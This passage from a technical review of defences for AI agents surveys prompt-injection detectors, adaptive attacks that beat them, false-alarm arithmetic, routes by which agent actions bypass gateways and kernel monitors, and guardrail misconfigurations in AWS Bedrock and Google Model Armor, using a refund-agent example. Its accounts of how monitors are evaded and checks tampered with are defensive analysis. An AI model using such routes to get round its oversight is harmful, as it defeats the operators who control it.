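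According to Fomin, such gaps arise because developers usually test a classifier on examples from the same datasets they trained it on. The classifier can then score well by learning what each dataset looks like. If all the e-mails in the training data are harmless and all the role-play prompts are attacks, it may learn to recognise e-mails and role-play. Fomin trained a classifier on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt fell from 0.996 under standard testing to 0.912. When Fomin left out a collection of real business e-mails from Enron, the classifier flagged 17% of them as attacks.

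Munirathinam makes the same objection to PromptSentinel-X, a classifier with a reported false-positive rate of 0.5%. Its developers measured that rate on 465 records from the collection they had trained it on.

The latest results for agents are more encouraging. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluated open detectors on the tool results of two agent benchmarks, one of them τ-bench with injections planted in product names. Both versions of PromptGuard 2 caught more than half of the injections on each benchmark with almost no false positives. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, both built to check outside content that reaches agents, caught more than 70%. The paper also found that changing only the format of harmless text changed the false-positive rate. According to the paper, rates will probably differ on the messier pages and documents of a real deployment.

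Real web pages seem to be harder for detectors. *BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 pairs of pages, one with an injection and one without, and most of the injections come from live websites. In the paper's tests, even the best language model prompted to act as a detector wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker whose e-mail fails can change it and send another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt their attack to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

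They used four kinds of attacker and chose the most promising for each defence. One used the target model's gradients to adjust the attack text. Another trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that came closer to working. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its best attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who competed to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

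The 12 defences fall into four classes:

- Prompting defences add text to the context, for example to mark which parts the model should trust or to repeat the user's request. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against all three.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The success rates against these three were 96% to 100%.
- Filtering defences place a separate detector before or after the model. Attacks succeeded 90% of the time or more against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.
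- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb. One of the two, MELON, let 95% of attacks through once the attacker knew its design, and the attackers bypassed the other, Data Sentinel, in every case.

Most of these defences had reported success rates near zero in their original papers. The filtering results matter most for someone buying a detector. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attack produced these results on AgentDojo:

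| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent then completed only about half as many harmless tasks as it did with no detector. PromptGuard barely affected either the harmless tasks or the attacks. It hardly stopped even the fixed attack, although Meta had found that it more than halved the success rate of the same style of attack on the same benchmark. Different thresholds, models and tasks could explain the difference, and neither figure will necessarily carry over to a new agent.

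The automated search used as the attacker in these tests received the detector's score after each attempt and could make 800 attempts. Someone attacking a retailer's agent might lack these advantages, but anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard or the Protect AI detector and run it to get the scores. Human competitors needed less help than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one competitor succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

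The search's success rate also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time both with no detector and with PromptGuard, and 49% of the time with PIGuard. Newer models may well be more resistant.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026, presented at ICML) measured how much an attacker gains from each further attempt. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model must complete a task without leaking a secret or approving something it shouldn't. Another language model attacks it for up to 15 rounds, reading each response before writing the next attack. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds, as if a customer had opened a new chat each time.

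On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was still rising at round 15. Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract has slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.

In three of the scenarios, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts and the responses to them won 13 of 36 contests, while one that forgot them won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

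Jain and colleagues tested models that had no separate detector and no tools, so their figures don't show how often an attack would trigger a refund. They do suggest that a success rate above 90% depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what each attempt reveals. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, and when Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, 67% worked again.

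### False alarms

Suppose the retailer's twelve features run 100,000 checks a day and 1 in 1,000 of the checked texts is hostile. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts will catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless texts. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95, or 8.7%, are real.

If *p* is the share of texts that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When attacks are rare, lowering *f* can raise this share far more than raising *d* can. Catching every attack would raise it from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If only 1 text in 10,000 were hostile, fewer than 1% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

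For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. A 1% false-positive rate is a demanding target. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses 5% for its main comparisons and treats 1% as a stricter setting that is closer to real deployment.

Putting Fomin's measured rates for indirect injections into the same 100,000 checks gives a less comfortable picture than the invented detector does:

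| Detector | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (95%, 1%) | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (37.3%, 0.4%) | 37 | 400 | 8.5% |
| Fomin's own classifier at a high threshold (53.1%, 3.7%) | 53 | 3,696 | 1.4% |
| Judge with the most aggressive instructions (93%, 18.9%) | 93 | 18,881 | 0.5% |

The retailer's texts will differ from Fomin's datasets, so these are illustrations rather than forecasts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measures how often seven detectors block harmless requests. It gives a similar warning about its rates because it deliberately uses harmless text that resembles an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool results and then calculating how many tasks they would block.

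The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks in a run. If a harmless run passes through 20 independent checks, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.99^20, so 18.2% of such runs are interrupted at least once. For the kettle run, which has eight checks, the chance at the same rate is 7.7%. To interrupt only 1% of harmless runs with 20 checks, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.

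Real checks are rarely independent. If the same classifier reads a customer's message and then her e-mail, her phrasing may trigger it both times. This overlap means fewer runs are interrupted, but the interruptions are concentrated on certain customers, who may find that the agent never works for them. It also limits the benefit of combining detectors. An attack that gets past one classifier has a good chance of getting past another with similar training data, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

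### Does an imperfect detector still help?

Defenders reply that an imperfect detector is still useful because it makes attacks take more effort and produces alerts. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying detectors can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many more people paste well-known jailbreaks into the retailer's chat than run automated searches against it.

The best evidence on how much effort an attack takes comes from jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable.

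That improvement covers only some requests. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes it to companies' dedicated work on a subset of misuse and says that other requests still take about ten minutes to jailbreak. Times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a production system for blocking jailbreaks, also measures success by the hours testers need to find a serious vulnerability. The system first runs a lightweight classifier on the model's internal activity, then a set of classifiers that needs more compute. Investing this heavily in a narrow set of requests can evidently slow attacks, but a retailer that installs an open classifier should expect much less protection.

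The attempt counts from Nasr and colleagues give a rough measure of how much harder detectors make prompt injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PromptGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 21, and PIGuard raised it to 46. With GPT-5 Mini, the median fell from 58 to 45 under PromptGuard. These medians leave out scenarios the search never solved, so they understate the benefit somewhat. But even 46 automated attempts cost very little, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on many orders. A detector that triples the attempts needed to steal $38 may deter someone working by hand, but probably not someone who plans to repeat the theft a thousand times.

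The argument about alerts is stronger if the retailer groups them by account. Reviewing the example's 1,094 daily alarms one by one, at two minutes each, would take 36 hours of staff time. But an attacker who needs 21 attempts may set off several alarms from one account before succeeding, while most false alarms are scattered across different customers. If a harmless run has eight independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 18,500. Shared phrasing would make such clusters more common, but alerting staff only on an account's third flag would still be far more selective than alerting them on every flag.

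Jain and colleagues also found that when the defending model could read the previous rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% on three scenarios. An attacker can hide the connection between attempts by using new accounts or sending each e-mail from a different address. An attacker who practices on a downloaded copy of the detector may then attack the real system without setting off any alarms.

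### Before an irreversible action

Even the hypothetical detector, which is better than most of the measured ones, lets through 5 attacks a day. That may be acceptable for product descriptions, but a detector should not be the only check before a refund. The rule that compares the two cards adds a second check.

Another barrier is to keep the attacker's text away from the model that decides on the refund. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a separate worker agent read each tool result and return only values in a fixed format. In the support agent, the worker could read Monday's e-mail and return an order number and a type of complaint. The format would have no field for a card, so the courier's hidden line would not reach the deciding model. The worker could still return a false value, such as the wrong order number, so the refund would need its own check.

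In tests on AgentDojo, 2.2% of attacks succeeded with this isolation alone, and further checks reduced that to 0.8%. The agent completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.5% with no defence. Wen and colleagues report that the design also withstands adaptive attackers, but they ran those tests themselves, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because these defences would block the attacks by design in most of the chosen scenarios. They caution that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

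Detectors are still worth running on tool results, particularly early in a run. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that an injection succeeded 61% of the time in the first result, 15% in the second and 6% in the third. The support agent searches the mailbox first, so a detector on that search's results checks the least trusted text at the point where an injection is most likely to succeed.

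The false-alarm rate should determine what happens after a flag. If the support agent handles 2,000 refund claims a day and the mailbox detector flags 1% of harmless e-mails, automatically refusing flagged claims would turn away about 20 honest customers a day. If staff review flagged claims instead, those customers get their money a little later, and the staff have about 20 extra claims to read each day.

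## Which actions bypass a shared checkpoint?

If the retailer puts one gateway in front of its tool servers, all twelve features can share the gateway's checks. But an agent can also write a file, start a program or open its own connection, and these actions bypass the gateway.

To count these routes systematically for their framework, guardscope, Toyoda and colleagues listed the paths from a model's decision to its effect and worked out which ones a control covers from each position. They then tested part of the result on running systems.

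### Fifteen paths from decision to effect

The table lists 15 paths in nine families. Several involve tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The last column gives a hypothetical example for the support agent.

| Family | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness process | Function with no outside effect | A function adds up the prices in an order |
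| | Direct file or network operation | A built-in tool saves the customer's photo of the kettle to disk |
| Started programs | Program that ends with its tool call | A script converts a receipt to text |
| | Background process | The script leaves a process running after the tool call returns |
| Network connections | Direct connection | The refund function connects straight to the payment company |
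| | Local helper | The refund function asks another program on the same machine to pay |
| Remote tool server | Tool call over HTTP | The harness sends the refund request to a payment server |
| Local tool server | Tool call over standard input and output | The harness starts a mailbox server and exchanges text with it |
| | Tool call over another local channel | The harness reaches the mailbox server through a local socket |
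| Nested tool call | Call wrapped in a function | A "resolve complaint" function calls the payment server |
| Delegation | Call to another agent | The reception agent passes the case to the refund agent |
| Deferred execution | Scheduled job | The agent schedules a refund for midnight |
| Outside tool calls | Output used directly | The harness pays if the answer contains "refund approved" |
| | Other protocol operation | The harness reads a document from the order server without calling a tool |
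| | Request from a tool server | The payment server asks the harness to query the model or the customer |

Some of these paths differ mainly in timing. If a script finishes before its tool call returns, the check on that call covers everything the script does, but if it leaves a process running, nothing checks what that process does later. A scheduled job is even harder to trace because the scheduler runs it, outside the harness's own processes.

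A developer could easily create the "output used directly" path by accident. Suppose the harness searches each answer for "refund approved" and pays the customer when it finds the phrase. The model hasn't made a tool call, so a check on tool calls never runs. Toyoda and colleagues give the real example of Aider, a coding assistant that parses the model's response to make changes.

The agent's tools determine how many of the paths matter. In the kettle run, the support agent has no tool for running scripts or scheduling jobs, so an attacker who controls only the model's output can't use those paths. The attacker could use them if the retailer later gave the agent a general-purpose shell for converting receipts, which might look like a minor convenience.

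### Which paths each position covers

Toyoda and colleagues use three labels for the outcome of an action. An action is "checked" if its route crosses an enforcement point, whatever the verdict. It is "bypassed" if nothing on the route evaluates or blocks it, and "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks the route.

They applied these labels to eight designs, from no control at all to enforcement in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. The counts below come from analysing the designs, not from tests:

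| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| That gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
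| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The plain gateway checks only tool calls over HTTP. Harness permissions, such as the permission modes in Claude Code, also cover calls to local tool servers, functions inside the harness and programs the harness starts. A kernel control misses only functions that have no effect outside the harness's memory and, possibly, scheduled jobs that run somewhere it doesn't monitor.

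In nearly every design, whether the shared checkpoint covers delegated actions depends on how the agents are set up. If the retailer's refund agent shares the reception agent's dispatcher or inherits its settings, the same checks apply to both. If a different team built the refund agent with its own harness, those checks may not apply to it.

Five paths bypass every design below the kernel:

- direct file and network operations by the harness process
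- requests to a local helper
- background processes
- scheduled jobs
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

Combining a gateway with harness permissions does not cover them, because neither control is on these routes.

Some of the counts are debatable. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of direct operations. If the harness asks for permission before an edit, it seems reasonable to count that edit as checked, even though the resulting disk operation bypasses the dispatcher. Similarly, a harness check can inspect the amount and the card before the refund function starts, but not the connections the function then opens. If the retailer trusts its own function, checking the arguments may be enough.

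The count for harness permissions with a gateway may also be slightly too low. In the analysis, a gateway alone can check a wrapped call if the wrapper sends the call through the gateway. The same call is counted as bypassed once harness permissions are added, although adding a second control should not remove coverage.

Among the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, mostly from documentation, gateways are the largest group but cover the fewest paths. Some vendors disclose such limits. According to its documentation, Runtime Guard controls only MCP tool calls, so it doesn't control Claude Code's built-in shell tool. HOL's *Non-coverage contract* publicly lists what its HOL Guard product doesn't cover, which varies with the harness, its version and the type of event. Buyers would benefit from asking every vendor for a similar list.

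A vendor's test results won't necessarily reveal a bypass. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested an MCP proxy for agents that run on a developer's own machine, and the proxy made the expected decision on 13 of 14 tool calls. The test script sent every call through the proxy, so it could not have detected an action that went around the proxy. Aravind says the proxy does not replace containers or virtual machines.

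### What a kernel control can't tell

A kernel control covers more paths than a gateway, but it can't identify the tool or session behind an event. When an agent issues a refund, the control receives the network address and the history of the process that opened the connection, but not the content of the request.

This is enough to enforce a rule such as "this process may connect only to the gateway", but not a limit on refunds.

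Toyoda and colleagues mention two other drawbacks. A kernel control also picks up activity from unrelated programs, and it has to run on the same machine as the agent. If the retailer used a cloud-hosted agent service, it probably couldn't install one.

### Fifteen actions under test

The experiments also used 15 actions, but these covered only four of the 15 paths. Seven of the actions were tool calls, either over HTTP or to a local server over standard input and output. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or opened network connections without going through the tool dispatcher.

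In the main experiments, guardscope replayed the same actions through a real harness called Pi without a language model, so differences between designs could not come from a model making different choices. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and guardscope compared that record with the log of the control under test. It accepted a logged refusal only if the sensor had found no trace of the action.

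A setup with harness permissions and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway checked all seven tool calls. In every run, the other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation.

For the kernel position, the team used the system described in *ActPlane* (2026). The system checked seven actions, allowing six and killing the other, a new process, as it started. It missed eight actions, which were all seven tool calls and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first.

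A kernel control can in principle cover tool calls, but only if it monitors the right operations, and ActPlane had no monitoring point for them. A retailer therefore can't assume that a kernel product covers 13 paths just because a control in the kernel could cover them.

The two controls missed almost entirely different actions. Together they would presumably have checked 14 of the 15, all except the UDP message. In another run, blocking direct outgoing connections prevented both of the workload's direct network actions, so adding that block should prevent the UDP message too. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers but did not test this combination.

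*ActPlane* reports more favourable results for its system. Across 361 tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. It added 1.9% to 8.4% to total running time. But it was designed for rules about single events and sequences of events, which make up 45% of the policies in the paper's dataset, and it leaves rules about content to other tools.

The guardscope study is a preprint, and its results for the other 11 paths come from analysis alone. Toyoda and colleagues developed the list of paths with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol. The researchers and the models proposed lists independently, then reviewed each other's until they converged. This is a reasonable way to find paths, but it can't show that the list is complete.

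Tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, such as OpenAI's hosted web search, appear to bypass a shared checkpoint. The retailer's machine exchanges only model traffic with the provider, so even a kernel control on that machine would have no separate action to check.

The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the rule that a control can evaluate only what reaches it hardly depends on the experiments.

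### Sending a forbidden action first

Before each measurement, guardscope sends one action that the loaded policy must refuse. It starts measuring only after the enforcement point has refused the action and the refusal appears in the collected log. Without this readiness test, guardscope might start measuring before the control was working and wrongly count actions as bypasses.

Any deployment can copy this test. The retailer could create a dummy order and, after each release, have the support agent's harness request a refund to a card that doesn't match it. The test should confirm three things:

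- The harness receives a refusal.
- The refusal appears in the log that staff actually use.
- The payment system shows no refund.

The test request has to follow the same route as a real refund. A request sent straight to the gateway would pass even if a developer had changed the refund function to call the payment company directly. For the same reason, each of the twelve features needs its own test.

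The retailer should also repeat the test after system updates. ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine update could leave a machine without that control.

A readiness test works only for routes that the retailer already knows about. To find others, the retailer can compare the gateway's log with an independent record, as guardscope does with its kernel sensor. For refunds, the payment company's statement would be a good record to use. If a refund appears on the statement without a matching approval in the log, either the refund took another route or the log is incomplete, and the retailer needs to find out which.

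### A withdrawn claim of full mediation

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway built into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system for agents. The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from agent to system. For the July 2026 revision, Son rebuilt the test that lists these paths and found 59, of which the gateway mediated 43. Son withdrew the original claim.

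Ten of the other 16 paths need no verdict, because they only read descriptive information or don't reach any protected resource. The remaining six reach protected resources without a check, and they include operations for fetching data and sending messages, which an attacker could use to leak customer records. The gateway therefore covers 43 of the 49 paths that need a verdict, or 88%, which is not very reassuring because an attacker may need only one of the six.

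Son says that mediation is complete for the tools and functions available to an agent inside the system's sandbox. The six gaps are in a separate set of system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel. Son tested the gateway alone, but a published list of gaps is more useful to a buyer than an unexplained claim of 100% coverage.

The paper also describes how to bypass checks in a shared library, which runs in the same process as the agent's code. Other code in that process can skip the library, replace its checking function or change a verdict from "refuse" to "allow" before the harness reads it. Son demonstrates each bypass in a few lines of Python, without exploiting any bug in the library.

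An injected e-mail can't tamper with the support agent's enforcement point directly, because the agent has no tool for running code. A compromised software package inside the harness could, and so could the agent itself if the retailer allowed it to write and run Python in the harness process. The guardscope counts don't include this risk, since an action that crosses a tampered enforcement point still counts as checked.

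### Closing the network routes

The simplest remedy is forced egress, in which the network blocks every outgoing connection from the agent's machine except those to the gateway. If the refund function tried to call the payment company directly, the connection would fail. The developer would probably notice the failure on the first test and send the request through the gateway instead.

Forcing an agent's outbound traffic through a gateway doesn't affect what the agent does on its own machine, such as deleting files. It also doesn't catch harmful requests to permitted destinations. If the agent put another customer's address into a request that the gateway normally forwards, only a check on the request's content could stop it.

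The retailer can also put its local tool servers behind the gateway. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, this raises the number of checked paths from one to three. Monday's e-mail would then pass through the gateway on its way from the mailbox server to the support agent, and the gateway could scan it for the courier's hidden line.

A developer could still add a local server and forget to put it behind the gateway. Forced egress helps if the server needs the network. For example, an unrouted mailbox server on the agent's machine couldn't reach the mailbox, so the mistake would show up quickly. But a server that only reads local files would keep working, and nothing at the gateway would reveal the mistake.

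These two measures may be enough for refunds, because the retailer can't pay anyone without using the network. Forced egress should stop a background process or scheduled job on the same machine from contacting the payment company. Both can also act locally, and the guardscope analysis counts them as bypassing the checkpoint, but local actions matter less for an agent whose main danger is sending money to the wrong card.

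### Mediation at the system boundary

An agent that writes and runs code needs broader coverage. *Kairos* puts its monitor at the edge of a small virtual machine that holds the whole agent, so the monitor also covers scripts the agent has just written. A firewall redirects all outgoing traffic to a proxy that decrypts it, so the monitor gets the content of each request as well as its address. This gives the monitor some of the information a kernel control lacks.

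The monitor can also postpone a decision. It releases an action immediately if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient, come from a source the operator trusts and the destination is allowed to receive the data. Otherwise, it can hold a file change or a request that would change another system, and let the agent continue with a stand-in response. A second language model or a person later decides whether to release the action, and can consider what the agent did next. If the agent needs the real response, as when it fetches a web page, the decision has to be made before the action runs.

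Suppose the retailer has declared its order system trusted, but not its mailbox. A refund to the card on file could go ahead, because its number comes from the order system. A refund to the card number in the courier's hidden line would have to wait, because that number appears only in an e-mail.

On AgentDojo, which plants attacks in tool results, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as without the defence. When the monitor refused every doubtful action instead of holding it, the agent completed only 42.7% of these tasks. On a related benchmark where the attacker rewrites its injections up to six times, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

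These results come from a benchmark that only simulates its tools, so the monitor didn't run at the real boundary. Instead, an adapter passed it each tool call with its name and arguments. A deployed monitor would receive file operations and web requests, which are harder to match to a rule about refunds.

The monitor in *Kairos* logs traffic to the model provider but always lets it through, so tools hosted by the provider could act without a check. The monitor also does not cover the virtual machine's system disk, which holds the agent's installed tools and credentials.

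*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks a coding agent's system calls before the kernel executes them. A list of 60 permitted patterns and a store of earlier decisions settle almost all of them. A language model handles the rest, about 8 of the 28,000 decisions in an average task. It uses the user's task and the current tool call to assess whether the operation is necessary and safe. As in *Kairos*, outgoing traffic must go through a proxy.

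In one attack, a tool called `validate_patch` does check a code change, but it also deletes a system file containing password data. The tool call's name and arguments look harmless, so checking them gives no grounds for blocking it. AgentBouncer blocks only the deletion, so the agent can still finish its task.

Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. When the attack was hidden in a malicious tool, 7.1% succeeded, compared with 100% under Drift, a defence that compares tool calls with a plan. The agent solved 72.9% of its coding tasks in runs without an attack, about the same as without supervision. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, and their design leaves several gaps:

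- It allows all connections within the machine, on the grounds that they can't send data outside. But a local helper, one of the five paths that bypass every design below the kernel, could still change records at the agent's request, unless AgentBouncer also supervises the helper.
- The model that judges a file operation isn't shown what the agent is writing. Of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a file that runs whenever a shell starts, 5 succeeded.
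- A change may do no harm until after the run, for example when another system executes the code.
- An approval can outlast the facts behind it. If an attacker rewrites a script after AgentBouncer has approved running it, the stored approval still applies, although AgentBouncer would judge any new operations the script attempts. Stored approvals account for 2 of the 36 successful attacks.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to coding tasks that took about a minute without it. A developer might accept that delay from an unattended agent, but a customer waiting in a support chat probably wouldn't. The support agent has only three fixed tools, so the retailer would do better to start with forced egress and put its tool servers behind the gateway.

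## How does a shared guardrail come to be misconfigured?

Even if every action passes through a shared guardrail, one wrong setting can switch off its protection or stop the business. The retailer will get complaints within minutes if a mistake makes all twelve of its features fail, but it may not notice that the checks are off until money is missing, because the features still work normally.

Amazon and Google both document their shared guardrails in enough detail to work out what each mistake would do.

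### Amazon Bedrock's organisation-wide guardrails

Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers call AI models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. A large company usually has many AWS accounts, perhaps one per team, under one management account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator create a guardrail in the management account and enforce it on every model call in the other accounts. AWS says its guardrails block up to 88% of harmful content, so even a perfectly configured guardrail would let some through.

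The administrator writes a short policy file that gives the guardrail's identifier and version, the region where it applies, the parts of the input to check and the models to cover. Each of these entries can go wrong, and so can the permissions and quotas around them:

| Mistake | What follows | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed guardrail identifier | Every Bedrock call in the targeted accounts fails | Errors in all features |
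| Missing permission to use the guardrail | Calls fail for whoever lacks the permission | `AccessDenied` errors |
| Guardrail contains an automated reasoning policy | Unsupported, and likely to make calls fail | Errors on model calls |
| Account's quota too small for the extra checks | The account reaches its limit at busy times | Probably errors that come and go with traffic |
| No entry for a region | Calls there run without the organisation's guardrail | No error |
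| Applications may choose what to check | Text they leave out goes unchecked | No error |
| Model on the exclusion list | Calls to it run without the organisation's guardrail | No error |
| Policy still names an old version | The old rules stay in force | No error |

The malformed identifier causes the most visible damage. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, it makes all Bedrock calls fail across the target organisation. If the administrator drops one character when pasting the identifier, the support agent can't make its first model call, so no refund goes out unchecked. The customer with the cracked kettle gets an error message, and so does everyone using the other eleven features.

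Other AWS pages describe the outcome differently. The launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, lists both "non-enforcement of safeguards" and unusable models as consequences of a wrong identifier. *About invalid effective policy alerts* explains that an account whose policy fails validation keeps its last valid policy, so an administrator who had just tightened the rules might wrongly believe that the new ones applied. The result probably depends on whether AWS catches the error while validating the policy or only when it tries to apply the guardrail to a model call. The retailer can find out by deliberately entering a wrong identifier in a test account.

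Permissions are easy to overlook because the guardrail belongs to a different account from the application. Each caller needs permission to apply the guardrail, and AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* recommends testing that permission from every identity that will use the guardrail before enforcing it. If the guardrail can send work to other regions, callers need permission there too. The support agent may well break before the other features, since a careful team will have given it only the few permissions it needed.

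Automated reasoning checks compare a model's answer with a set of logical rules, such as a retailer's refund policy. Organisation-level guardrails don't support these checks. In January 2026, when organisation-level enforcement was still in preview, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) warned that including them would cause failures at run time. The current advice is only to verify that the guardrail contains none.

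When an organisation adds a shared guardrail, the checks count towards the quota of the account that makes the model call, not the management account's. A feature that ran well within its limit could therefore reach it when traffic is high, even though the team running it has changed nothing.

### Bedrock settings that fail silently

A Bedrock guardrail works only in the region where the administrator created it, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* tells customers to create a separate one for each region they want to cover. Suppose the retailer's policy covers only Virginia and one team moves its feature to Frankfurt to shorten response times. The feature still works, but the organisation's guardrail no longer checks it.

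Tags are a subtler problem. A Bedrock application can tag the parts of its input that it wants checked, and the administrator decides whether the guardrail respects those tags. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* gives two options. Under `comprehensive`, the default, the guardrail checks everything. Under `selective`, it checks only tagged text, with different rules for input that has no tags:

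- In the system prompt, which holds the application's standing instructions, it checks nothing.
- In the conversation, it checks everything.

Under `selective`, a developer who tags one sentence of a conversation excludes the rest from the check, even without malicious intent. In *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS describes conversational applications that may need to evaluate only the user's input, leaving out search results and earlier messages. That can be reasonable for a chatbot, but if the support agent's developer tagged only the chat message, the guardrail would skip Monday's e-mail, which contains the courier's hidden line.

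AWS calls `comprehensive` the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on callers. But the sample policy on its syntax page sets the system prompt to `selective`, so anyone who copies the sample gets no check on untagged system prompts. This matters little if the prompt contains only the retailer's own text, but more if the harness inserts customers' names or notes. Similarly, the preview documentation advised administrators to set the older `input_tags` option to `ignore`, but the code sample next to that advice set it to `honor`.

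The policy can also exempt particular models. AWS's sample excludes two embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search. This is reasonable because guardrails don't support such models and, according to the preview documentation, calls to them would otherwise fail. It would be riskier if an administrator excluded the support agent's model to end an outage and forgot to remove the exclusion. If a model is on both the included and excluded lists, AWS excludes it.

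Finally, the policy must name a numbered version of the guardrail, which nobody can edit once it is published. This prevents a team from quietly weakening the rules. But when an administrator improves the working draft, the changes don't take effect until they publish a new version and put its number in the policy.

### Google's Model Armor

Model Armor is Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, and one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues got past. An administrator can set a baseline for it, called floor settings. Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources in projects, which can sit in folders within an organisation. The retailer might have one project for each feature.

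Model Armor can run in inspect-only mode, in which it logs what it would have refused but lets it through. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in this mode to find out how often the filters would block real traffic. The risk is that nobody later switches it to blocking. *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a command that connects Model Armor to a project's Gemini models, in inspect-only mode by default. Blocking requires a second command, so if an administrator runs only the first, Model Armor detects violations but doesn't stop them. This misconfiguration shows up as a log entry for a violation followed by a normal answer. If nobody has turned on Google's logging service, there is no log entry either, and Google says that inspect-only mode then yields no useful information.

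Requests can also get through in blocking mode, because Model Armor only returns a verdict and the service that called it has to stop the request. Google's own platform stops flagged requests. If the retailer's harness calls Model Armor directly and a developer has it only record the verdict, flagged requests go through, just as they do in inspect-only mode.

### Floors that a project can lower

Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that when settings conflict, those at the lower level take precedence, although the name "floor settings" suggests that an organisation sets a minimum and its projects can only add to it. If a folder requires a filter for malicious links and a project inside it sets its own floor with only injection detection, the project's settings override the folder's, and the project can apparently do without the link filter.

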